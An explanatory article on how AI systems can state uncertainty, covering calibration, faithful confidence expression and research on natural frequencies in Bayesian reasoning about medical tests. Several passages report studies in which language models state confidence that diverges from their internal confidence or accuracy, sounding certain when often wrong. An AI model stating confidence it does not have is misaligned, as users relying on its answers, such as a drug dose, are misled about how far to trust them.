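# Natural Frequencies, Percentages and Words: How AI Systems Can State Uncertainty So That People Understand It

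## What an AI system's statement of uncertainty has to achieve

Uncertainty communication means telling people how likely a claim is to be true. Doctors do it when they explain a test result, and weather forecasters when they give a chance of rain. Psychologists have studied for decades how readers interpret such statements. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage did some of the best-known work, on natural frequencies, which are counts that follow one population through its subgroups. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now answer medical, legal and technical questions, and many of their answers are uncertain. Whether readers end up with the right degree of belief depends partly on the model and partly on the wording.

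Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the dose of a drug, and its answer, 250 mg, has a 70% chance of being right. The chatbot can express that chance in at least four ways.

| Form | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "The dose is 250 mg. I am 70% sure." |
| Simple frequency (one chance written as a count) | "The dose is 250 mg. Of 10 answers like this one, 7 are right." |
| Word | "The dose is likely 250 mg." |
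| Silence | "The dose is 250 mg." |

If an AI system sees a 70% chance that a dose is 250 mg, the word "likely" happens to convey that rather well. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) cites a survey in which people put "likely" at a median of 70%, with the middle half of the replies between 65% and 75%. An answer with no such word sounds too certain. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a second language model score how sure a sentence sounds, and one of the examples they gave it was the bare sentence "The answer is 100", with the top score of 1.0. A user who reads only "The dose is 250 mg" may well take a 70% chance for a certainty.

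### Four links between the model and the decision

A statement of uncertainty is the second of four stages. The model has some internal confidence in its answer, it produces a statement, the reader forms a belief, and the reader decides what to do. Any one of these stages can go wrong even when the other three do not.

Internal confidence is a technical term here and implies nothing about what a model feels. Researchers often estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. It is misleading when it does not match how often the model is right. If the training data mostly contain an outdated guideline, a model may give that guideline's dose of 250 mg in 19 of 20 attempts and be wrong all 19 times.

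The statement can then misreport whatever confidence the system has. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the probabilities that a small forecasting model wrote down with the output of a probe, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity. Forecasts that the model put at 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those at 75% only 44% of the time. The probe's average error was less than half that of the written probabilities (0.044 against 0.093), but the written probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the probe did.

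The statement also has to leave the reader with an accurate belief. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that people interpret the same probability word differently, so readers can misunderstand even an accurate prediction. The language models in that study also rated such words as more probable than people usually do, with the largest gap for "possible". If a model uses "possible" for a fairly good chance, its reader may therefore underestimate that chance.

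A reader who understands the uncertainty correctly still has to weigh the stakes before deciding what to do. If there is a 30% chance that the dose is wrong, calling the pharmacist is worthwhile when a wrong dose would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as the trouble of calling. A reader who mistakenly thought the chance was 5% would call only if a wrong dose were more than 20 times as bad.

Some evidence suggests that stated uncertainty affects people's decisions only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI system's certainty was high, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants' confidence in their final answers, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.25 with no uncertainty display to 4.09 with a display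 for the whole output and 3.96 with one for the relations within it. A useful display would lower confidence mainly where the AI system is wrong, but the study found no significant difference in the effect between right and wrong AI answers. Both results concern how sure people felt, which is only a rough guide to what they would do.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its statements that prove right at that confidence. Of 100 answers that a calibrated model gives at 80%, about 80 are right, and of 100 answers at 60%, about 60 are right. A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because it is either right or wrong. Checking calibration requires many answers given at the same stated confidence, so that the share that are right can be compared with that confidence.

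The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the error is 0.10.

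By this measure, some current models do well on some tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports errors of 0.066 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models compared all had errors above 0.157. On question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers with 90 to 100% confidence, while Fable 5's confidence varied more widely. Across the models in that audit, answers given with 90 to 100% confidence were right far less often than that.

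ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a certain place on a certain day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a speaker does best on average by stating the true belief. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25% each time. The Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, so it is not a pure test of calibration, but a model that loses to honest guessing is clearly overstating something.

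### Faithful expression

Faithful expression means that the confidence a model states matches its internal confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a common way to measure it. They give each claim in an answer two scores between 0 and 1. Internal confidence is the share of the model's repeated answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone. In practice, a second language model estimates this probability. The faithfulness of an answer is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores across its claims.

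If the researcher in the drug dose example asks for the dose 20 more times, and 14 answers are compatible with 250 mg while 6 contradict it, internal confidence is 0.7. The scoring model that Liu and Cohan used gave sentences with "likely" an average decisiveness of 0.71, so "The dose is likely 250 mg" would score 0.99 for faithfulness. "Almost certain", with a decisiveness of 0.93, would score 0.77, and the dose stated without a hedge, with a decisiveness of 1.0, would score 0.70.

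A model can be calibrated without being faithful. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Suppose that its internal confidence is 90% for half of its answers and 30% for the other half, and that both figures are accurate. Out of 100 answers, 45 in the first half and 15 in the second are right, for a total of 60, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But every confidence it states is 30 points away from its internal confidence, and the user asking about a drug dose cannot tell whether the answer has a 90% or a 30% chance of being right.

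A model's wording can also match its internal confidence and still mislead readers about its accuracy. Gani and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.68, and its average internal confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the method of estimation. The model answered 6.3% of the questions correctly. The comparison is not exact, because both averages cover all the steps of the model's written reasoning, and a series of fairly secure steps can end in a wrong answer. Still, a reader who took the wording at face value would have trusted the answers far too much.

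Two arguments suggest that a model's internal confidence should matter even to someone who only wants to know whether 250 mg is correct. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, argue that a model may look calibrated against the facts and yet misstate its own confidence, which makes it risky to rely on. Yona and colleagues make the practical point that a model can match its words to its internal state using only information it already has, whereas matching them to the world requires knowledge it may lack. Both arguments seem sound, but stating internal confidence faithfully is valuable only as far as that confidence is a good guide to the truth.

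An AI system that refused to answer whenever it was uncertain would not have to put its uncertainty into words, but it would also withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and a typical ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. To reduce errors to 5% by not answering, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Answering with an honest qualification keeps that information available.

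### How faithfully current models state their confidence

Yona and colleagues found that state-of-the-art models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of the faithfulness score that gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence. They treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, which is what a model would get if it always sounded fully certain. But by the same calculation, a model that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75, and its wording would be just as uninformative, so even 0.7 is weak evidence that a model's wording follows its confidence.

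A model could in principle use words in its own consistent way, and an attentive user might learn what they mean. Liu and Cohan tested whether models are consistent in this way, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when unsure, sampled 20 further answers to each question, and computed the average internal confidence that went with each word. The figures below are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions, PopQA has questions about people and works that are often obscure, MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

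| Word | SimpleQA | PopQA | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, it overstates the model's confidence on SimpleQA and greatly understates it on SciQ. The subject of the question changes the meaning more than the choice of word does. GPT-5's words were also unstable in meaning. The typical error in predicting its internal confidence from the word was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. The models kept their words in a fairly steady order, but much of that came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, GPT-5's rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.83 to 0.33. The wording of a single answer can also greatly overstate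 or understate the model's confidence. Qwen3-32B called itself "uncertain" about a handball player's birthplace although none of its repeated answers contradicted the claim, and GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans "are often more hostile to algae" with an internal confidence of 0.25.

Stating confidence as a number does not remove the difficulty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On classification tasks, the correlation across questions between a model's rating and the probability it internally assigned to its answer averaged only 0.135. Many models gave ratings mostly near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to show that one answer is less certain than another.

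Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, which gives them space to express doubt. Gani and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, including ordinary ones for comparison, on mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They estimated internal confidence from the model's hidden states, from the probabilities of its next words, and from repeated sampling. Scores for the reasoning models mostly fell between 0.64 and 0.78, and the three methods often disagreed about the same text.

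Comparing models with the same base is more informative. After training on reasoning examples, Llama-3.1-8B sounded much less sure on graduate-level questions (decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46), while its internal confidence, as estimated from hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53, and that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The ordinary models' scores may be slightly inflated, because a model that is nearly always confident and nearly always sounds confident will score well even if its wording doesn't track changes in its confidence. But the reasoning models' added "wait" and "maybe" clearly did not reflect added doubt. Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful barely changed the reasoning models' average scores. The scores also cover the whole written reasoning, so they may not hold for a short final answer, which is often all that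 a user reads.

The first half of the chain is thus unreliable in many models, though the better calibration results suggest that this could improve. Even with a calibrated model, the person with the drug dose would still have to form a belief from a sentence and make a decision. The remaining question is which wording gives the reader the right belief for the task.

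## Natural frequencies and reasoning from test results

A doctor who knows how accurate a test is still has to work out what a positive result means for the patient. Most people get this wrong when they read the figures as percentages. More people get it right when they read the same figures as natural frequencies, though they are often still a minority. Psychologists have studied this difference since the 1990s, and their standard example is a problem about breast cancer screening.

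### The mammography problem with probabilities

Suppose that 1% of the forty-year-old women who go to routine screening have breast cancer. This is the base rate, or how common the disease is before test results are considered. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer (the hit rate, or sensitivity) and for 9.6% of the women without it (the false-alarm rate). If a woman from this group has a positive mammogram, how likely is it that she has cancer?

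The answer is the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that come from women who have the disease. Bayes' rule gives this value. In the formula, p stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given".

p(cancer | positive) = p(cancer) × p(positive | cancer) ÷ [p(cancer) × p(positive | cancer) + p(no cancer) × p(positive | no cancer)]

= 0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

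So the woman has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Few people guess anything so low. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite a report from 1982 by David Eddy, whose problem they adapted, that 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%. Eddy thought that these physicians had confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. The true figure is low because women without cancer outnumber women with it by 99 to 1, so false alarms produce far more positive results than the disease does. (The figures belong to a textbook exercise and do not describe mammography today.)

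### The same problem with natural frequencies

Now imagine 1,000 women who go to screening. Ten of them have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. That makes 103 women with a positive result, and 8 of them have cancer. Dividing 8 by 103 gives 7.8% again.

| Step | With probabilities | With natural frequencies |
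|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 100% − 1% = 99% | in the text: 990 |
| Cancer and a positive test | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | in the text: 8 |
| No cancer and a positive test | 99% × 9.6% = 9.5% | in the text: 95 |
| All positive tests | 0.8% + 9.5% = 10.3% | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Share of these with cancer | 0.8% ÷ 10.3% = 7.8% | 8 of 103 |

Whoever prepared the counts has already done the subtraction and both multiplications. The reader only has to add two whole numbers and compare one of them with the total, and doesn't need the base rate because the 8 and the 95 already depend on it.

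Someone applying the figures to a group with a different base rate can reuse the hit rate and false-alarm rate but has to recalculate the counts. If 10% of the women had cancer instead of 1%, and both rates stayed the same, there would be 80 true positives and about 86 false ones. The chance of cancer after a positive test would be 48%.

### What makes a frequency natural

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain natural frequencies with an imaginary doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, and 10 of them had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 showed a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient comes in with the symptom, she only has to recall that she has seen it in 8 people with the disease and 95 without. Collecting cases as they come, without deciding beforehand how many sick and healthy people to include, is called natural sampling, and the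 resulting counts are natural frequencies.

Medical researchers often recruit groups of a chosen size instead, such as 100 women with cancer and 100 without. About 80 women in the first group and 10 in the second will test positive. These are counts of actual women, but they don't reflect the base rate of cancer, because the researchers chose to make the groups equal. Pooling the groups gives 80 cancers among 90 positive tests, which would suggest that a woman who tests positive has an 89% chance of cancer. That would be correct only if half of all women had cancer.

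"80 in 100" and "9.6 in 100" are not natural frequencies, because each hundred is a different group of women and the reader has to multiply by the base rate to combine them. "8 of the 10" and "95 of the 990" keep the groups in proportion, because 10 and 990 are parts of the same 1,000. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, stress that a natural frequency has meaning only in relation to the other counts from its sample. "1 of 10" on its own is therefore a simple frequency, even though it looks like a branch of the tree.

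Loose use of the term "natural frequencies" has caused confusion. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies*, describes two publications from that year with opposite messages for doctors. A Cochrane systematic review of medical evidence concluded that patients and professionals understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. An article in a leading medical journal concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for explaining the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer attributes the contradiction to the definitions, not the data.

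### The founding experiments

In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded that people do not follow Bayes' rule at all when they weigh evidence. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage objected that most later experiments had given people probabilities or percentages, so the results might reflect the format more than how people reason. They tested this with 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students worked on 15 problems, on subjects ranging from HIV tests to drunk drivers. They saw each problem twice, in different formats, in sessions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the result of Bayes' rule, allowing for rounding, and the student's written work showed a sound method.

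Students got 16% of the problems right with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. Other versions of the problems gave only two figures: the share of all women who test positive (10.3%, or 103 of 1,000) and the share who test positive and have cancer (0.8%, or 8 of 1,000). Students got 28% of these right with probabilities and 50% with counts. The two-figure versions require no multiplication, so something else must explain the remaining gap. Part of the reason may be the answer format, since students working with counts filled in "___ out of ___" and could copy both numbers from the text, while the others had to give one woman's chance of having cancer as a percentage.

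Most of the wrong answers followed recognizable patterns. In 14% of all solutions, students gave the share of the whole population that had both the disease and a positive test, which is 8 of 1,000 in the mammography problem. Some gave the hit rate of 80%. Others subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate and got about 70%. The last two answers ignore the base rate.

A second experiment, with 15 students in Konstanz, compared single-event probabilities ("the probability is 80% that she will get a positive mammogram") with percentages of groups ("80% of women with breast cancer"). Students used a correct method in 66 of about 540 attempts with the first format and 60 of about 540 with the second. Describing many women instead of one did not help when the figures were still percentages. The sample was small, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted this result because the arithmetic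 is the same in both formats.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer then gave 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf problems about four diagnostic tests. According to *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), the physicians were right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. Gigerenzer later recalled in a column for psychologists that the physicians' most common estimate on the mammography problem was a 90% chance of cancer. In a reply to critics, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) add that natural frequencies helped on all four tests.

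The best-known figures from this study concern a test for hidden blood in the stool, which doctors use to screen for bowel cancer. The base rate was 0.3%, the hit rate 50% and the false-alarm rate 3%. Of 10,000 people, 30 have cancer and 15 of them test positive. About 300 of the people without cancer also test positive, so only about 1 positive result in 20 means cancer. Hoffrage and colleagues report that 1 of 24 physicians came close to this answer when given probabilities, and that the estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. When given natural frequencies, 16 of 24 found the answer. They did better on this problem than on the other three, since the overall average of 46% implies that physicians solved only about 39% of those.

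Hoffrage and colleagues also cite a result for 160 gynaecologists, whose share of correct answers rose from 21% with probabilities to 87% with natural frequencies. The doctors reached 87% after a training session that taught them to translate probabilities into counts, so that figure reflects both the training and the format and isn't directly comparable with the other results.

Natural frequencies also help with more complicated problems. When Hoffrage and colleagues gave 64 advanced medical students in Berlin four harder diagnostic tasks, some with several tests in sequence, the average share of correct answers rose from 7% with probabilities to 45% with natural frequencies. On a version of the mammography problem that allowed for unclear results, it rose from 1% to 59%. But natural frequencies become impractical for large problems. A tree of counts for one disease and ten yes-or-no symptoms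 would have 2,048 entries in its bottom row, far more than anyone could read or remember.

### The benefit across later studies

Later studies have mostly found a benefit, but a smaller one. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), a conference presentation, reported a meta-analysis that pooled 90 effects from 30 papers. McDowell and Jacobs published the full analysis in 2017. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, on average, people in the full analysis solved 4% of problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Correct answers were therefore about six times as common with natural frequencies, but people still failed to solve about three quarters of the problems.

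Adding a diagram to probabilities helped people about as much as replacing the probabilities with natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports from the same meta-analysis that visual aids raised accuracy from 4% to 26% with probabilities, and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies.

Weber and colleagues wanted to know what the unsuccessful readers do. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in each format and asked them to show their working. Each problem came with a tree diagram or an instruction to draw one. In the natural-frequency version, the researchers asked for a "proportion" so that students could answer with either a percentage or a count.

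In 49% of the natural-frequency problems, students turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. They solved 9% of these problems correctly, compared with 61% when they kept the counts. Students converted probabilities into counts in only 18% of the probability problems, but they solved 53% of those correctly, compared with 13% of the rest.

The students chose their own method, but Weber and colleagues found evidence that stronger students did not prefer counts. The most successful group, future teachers at academic secondary schools, solved 50% of the problems while the rest solved 21%, yet the two groups worked with counts about equally often (32% and 35%). The researchers attribute the limited use of counts to habit, since German schools teach statistics mainly through probabilities and people often stick to a familiar method when an easier one is available. If that is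 right, a text should also ask its question in counts ("how many of the women with a positive test have cancer?"), so that readers have no reason to convert the counts to probabilities.

*When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the simple claim that natural frequencies help. The researchers ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults from online panels in Britain. Natural frequencies did not significantly improve on probabilities when the wording came from earlier research. The benefit appeared only after the researchers rewrote the text.

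| Test in the problem | Comparison format | Natural frequencies, older wording | Natural frequencies, clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene test for diabetes | 3.4% (probabilities) | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| Prenatal test for Down syndrome | 4.3% (percentages, clearer wording) | 4.0% | 22.7% |
| Prenatal test for a genetic illness | 0.5% (probabilities) | 4.0% | 13.4% |

The changes to the wording were small. The older text said that a positive result was "not sure" for a woman whose child had Down syndrome, and then that "12 of every 15 such women" would test positive. The new text dropped the first remark and named the group next to each number. It introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", which makes it clearer that the two numbers should be added. Its question also followed the order of the answer blanks. Rewriting the description of the figures had a clear effect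 by itself, while rewriting only the question had a small and uncertain one.

In one of the experiments, most participants could do the final calculation but did not pick the right numbers out of the text. They answered the word problem correctly 10.0% of the time across all wordings, and many gave the base rate, 15 out of 10,000, as their answer. When they then received the same sum without the story, "12 out of (12 + 799)", they got it right 86.7% of the time.

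The Down syndrome row is the fairest test of the format because the percentages there also had the clearer wording. The numbers were also easy, with a base rate of 10%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. People still did about five times as well with natural frequencies. In the other two rows, both format and wording change between the probabilities and the last column, so those rows cannot show how much each contributed.

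The low scores also depend on who took part and under what conditions. Sirota and colleagues paid most participants 30 or 40 pence for a survey of about three minutes, whereas the Salzburg students spent about five minutes on each problem in their first session. Sirota and colleagues add that medical problems are harder than others and that students tend to be better with numbers than the general public. They also cite a study in which natural frequencies did not help pregnant women, their companions or midwives solve a problem about Down syndrome, and no midwife answered correctly. By contrast, almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples. An average such as 24% is therefore a poor guide to how any particular group of readers will do.

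### Two explanations

Researchers have argued for more than two decades about why natural frequencies help. One explanation, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed in 1995, is that human minds are adapted to counts. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby defended a stronger form of it.

1. Any method of calculation needs its information in a particular form. A pocket calculator made for Arabic numerals fails if someone enters binary numbers, but that does not show that it is unable to multiply.
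2. For most of their history, people learned how often things go together by meeting cases one after another. Percentages became common only in the 19th century.
3. If the mind has evolved ways to draw statistical inferences, they should therefore be suited to counts from experience.
4. Natural frequencies are the final tally of such counts, so readers can apply abilities that they already have.

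Animal studies give some support to the idea that experience teaches frequencies well. Bumblebees, ducks and rats change how they search for food when they find it more or less often, and people are good at noticing how often words and letters occur. The argument is weakest when it moves from experience to written problems, because reading "95 of 990" in a sentence is very different from meeting 990 women. Hoffrage and colleagues themselves say that learning from cases depends mainly on registering and remembering frequencies, while solving a written problem depends on reasoning and calculation.

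The rival explanation is that natural frequencies help because they make nested sets visible, which would help even if people had no special ability to process counts. Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman have defended this explanation, as have Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez.

1. The question about cancer is a question about sets: how many of the women with a positive test are also in the set of women with cancer?
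2. People can answer such questions with general reasoning if they see which set lies inside which.
3. Percentages hide this, because each is a share of a different group and every group appears as 100.
4. Natural frequencies reveal it, since the 8 are plainly among the 10, and the 10 among the 1,000. They also leave less arithmetic to do.

On this view, other formats should work just as well if they show the same structure. One is "chances," which Girotto and Gonzalez used. In this format, a woman has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and 8 of those 10 chances go with a positive test. The numbers describe one woman rather than a population, but they are nested in the same way.

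The two explanations overlap. According to Fenwick and colleagues, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their 1995 article already included the set relations and the simpler arithmetic, and that critics had confused natural frequencies with frequencies in general. Both sides expect simple frequencies such as "80 in 100" and "9.6 in 100" to be of little use, so evidence that they don't help supports neither explanation over the other.

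| Comparison | If minds are adapted to counts | If visible sets are what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Nested "chances" for one person, compared with counts of people | Counts should help more | Both should help equally |
| Realistic pictures of individual people, compared with plain diagrams of the same sets | Realistic pictures should help more | Both should help equally |
| Readers with strong analytic skills, compared with others | The gap should be small with counts, which people process easily | The gap should remain, because seeing the sets takes analysis |

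The evidence on the first comparison favours visible sets. Girotto and Gonzalez found that, even without frequencies, people reasoned better when the question made them identify both the subset and the larger set containing it. Fenwick and colleagues describe a training study in which students learned with either chances or frequencies, and both groups had diagrams. Between 64% and 74% solved the problems afterwards, and about 55% still did a week later. The data were about five times as probable if the two kinds of training were equally good as if they differed, which is moderate support for no difference.

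Research on pictures supports the same conclusion. Fenwick and colleagues report that more realistic icons made no difference in two experiments, and that diagrams helped only when they clarified relations between sets that the text had left unclear.

The evidence on analytic skill is harder to interpret. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, used differences between people to test whether readers process natural frequencies automatically or have to analyse them. According to Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich's summary, readers draw on similar mental resources for natural frequencies and probabilities. Numeracy, a person's skill with numbers, also predicts success with both formats. This seems to count against an automatic counting ability, but the psychologist Gary Brase, who defends the adaptation view, replies that numerate people may simply be better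 at turning a written problem into a form that suits this ability. His reply makes the adaptation view compatible with almost any difference between readers, so the view is hard to test in this way.

Visible sets also do not fully explain why some presentations help people reason better. In the experiment on Down syndrome, the clearer wording described the same groups in both formats, yet people did far worse with percentages than with counts. An obvious reason is that readers of the percentages still had to multiply. According to the summary of *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people reasoned better when they could handle a pack of cards representing the problem, even with single-event probabilities. Neither the explicit sets nor the countable layout of the cards fully accounted for this improvement.

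Even with natural frequencies, readers of the mammography problem must switch reference class, the group that a figure counts over. The text gives the 8 women as part of the 10 who have cancer, but the question is about the same 8 as part of the 103 who test positive. Eric Johnson and Elisabet Tubau, whose work Fenwick and colleagues review, attribute many errors to this switch. A reader who misses it will say "8 out of 10". Phrases such as "in addition to those 12 women" may help so much because they start to put the new group together for the reader.

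Visible sets and easier arithmetic seem to explain most of the benefit, and the evidence doesn't require a special mechanism for counts. Both explanations support describing a test by following one population through its subgroups. The nested-sets account also implies that a good diagram or carefully nested chances could help in the same way.

### Training, strategies and expertise

People can also learn to reason correctly from probabilities. In an experiment by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, which Hoffrage and colleagues describe, one group learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies and another learned to put them into Bayes' rule. Immediately afterwards, the first group got about 90% of answers right and the second got about 65%. Five weeks later, the first group still got 90% right, while the second got about 20%. All the test problems used probabilities, so the first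 group had learned to translate them without help.

Fenwick and colleagues point out a less familiar finding from that work, that participants who had learned the rule stayed at about 70% when they could earn a reward for good performance. Interviews showed that some had practised in the meantime. In a later study of South Korean medical students, training with frequency trees and training with the formula both led to about 86% correct answers. Students with no previous instruction gained more from the trees, but those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. The lasting advantage of natural frequencies may be greatest for people who learn the method once and don't practise.

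Without training, readers use various methods. Fenwick and colleagues report that Jan Woike and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 answers to such problems. Bayes' rule and five mistaken shortcuts together accounted for about 64% of the answers to problems stated in probabilities. People whose answers matched Bayes' rule usually said they had used all three figures, and they took longer. This does not prove they applied the formula, since another method can give the same number.

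For this reason, Fenwick and colleagues propose studying experts. They think natural frequencies help beginners use one good method, while people with mathematical training have others. The proposal fits the training results, but it is mostly a plan for research. The main evidence that experts do well with difficult probability formats is a manuscript that Fenwick's own group was still preparing.

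Natural frequencies can even make a problem harder when the reader has a different question. Fenwick and colleagues cite a study by Nathalie Stegmüller and colleagues, who asked for the chance that a woman both has breast cancer and receives a positive mammogram. In three of the five ways of presenting the problem, people did better with probabilities than with natural frequencies. In those three, the probability version already showed the answer, whereas readers of the natural frequency version had to find two numbers and combine them.

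Sirota and colleagues suggest that doctors should usually tell patients the positive predictive value and explain how they reached it, so that patients don't have to calculate it themselves. An AI system that reads mammograms could do the same whenever it has a sound estimate of the base rate. For example, it could say, "Of 103 women with a result like this, 8 have cancer." The full set of counts is then most useful as the explanation, because it shows a doctor where the 95 false alarms come from and lets them check whether a base rate of 10 in 1,000 suits this patient.

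## One chance in three formats: 20%, 1 in 5 and 20 in 100

Natural frequencies help people interpret test results largely because whoever prepares the counts has already done most of the arithmetic. Most statements of confidence from an AI system require no arithmetic. If a chatbot gives a drug dose and says there is a 20% chance it is wrong, the reader doesn't have to combine that percentage with any other figure. Writing "20 in 100" instead of "20%" saves no work, so any advantage of the count would have to have another source.

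Three common ways to write this chance in figures are as a percentage (20%), as a simple frequency (20 in 100), and in the 1-in-X format (1 in 5), which is a simple frequency whose numerator is always 1. If X is a whole number, the 1-in-X format has no values between certainty and 1 in 2, so it cannot express a 70% or 80% chance, and 30% has to become "about 1 in 3". An AI system that is usually more than half sure of its answers could use this format only for the chance of being wrong.

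### The dispute of 2011

In 2011, a review of many studies and a single trial seemed to give doctors opposite advice. The review, Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons. Health professionals and consumers together scored 0.69 standard deviations higher with natural frequencies than with percentages (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of natural frequencies did better than about three quarters of the people who read percentages. The studies behind the 0.69 figure were all about diagnostic or screening tests.

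The trial, by Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, was about drugs. According to NEJM Clinician, they randomly assigned nearly 3,000 adults from a nationally representative American sample to read tables of a treatment's benefits and harms in one of five formats:

- counts out of 1,000, which the trial called natural frequencies
- counts with a variable denominator (100, 1,000 and so on), chosen to keep the numerator above 1
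- percentages
- percentages together with counts out of 1,000
- percentages together with counts with a variable denominator

The participants then answered 18 questions online about what the tables meant. Scores were highest with percentages, but the average for every format was between 13 and 14, so the averages differed by less than one question.

Gigerenzer replied in the *BMJ* that Woloshin and Schwartz had compared statements such as "2% of people who took a drug had diarrhoea" with "20 in every 1,000", which is only a simple frequency. He wrote that the computational advantage of natural frequencies "does not apply to simple frequencies".

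Gigerenzer is right about the definitions, and the two results are compatible. A table in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* lists three features that natural-frequency problems combine: whole numbers, counts that keep the proportions of the original population, and a question that asks for an answer in the form "__ out of __". Experiments such as the one in Salzburg changed all three at once. A single chance has no subgroups to keep in proportion, so we cannot tell from those experiments whether writing it in whole numbers would help.

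However, the reply doesn't explain why percentages did better. If simple frequencies just had no advantage, the formats should have done equally well. A likely reason is that "2%" is one number and "20 in 1,000" is two, so a table of counts takes longer to read and compare.

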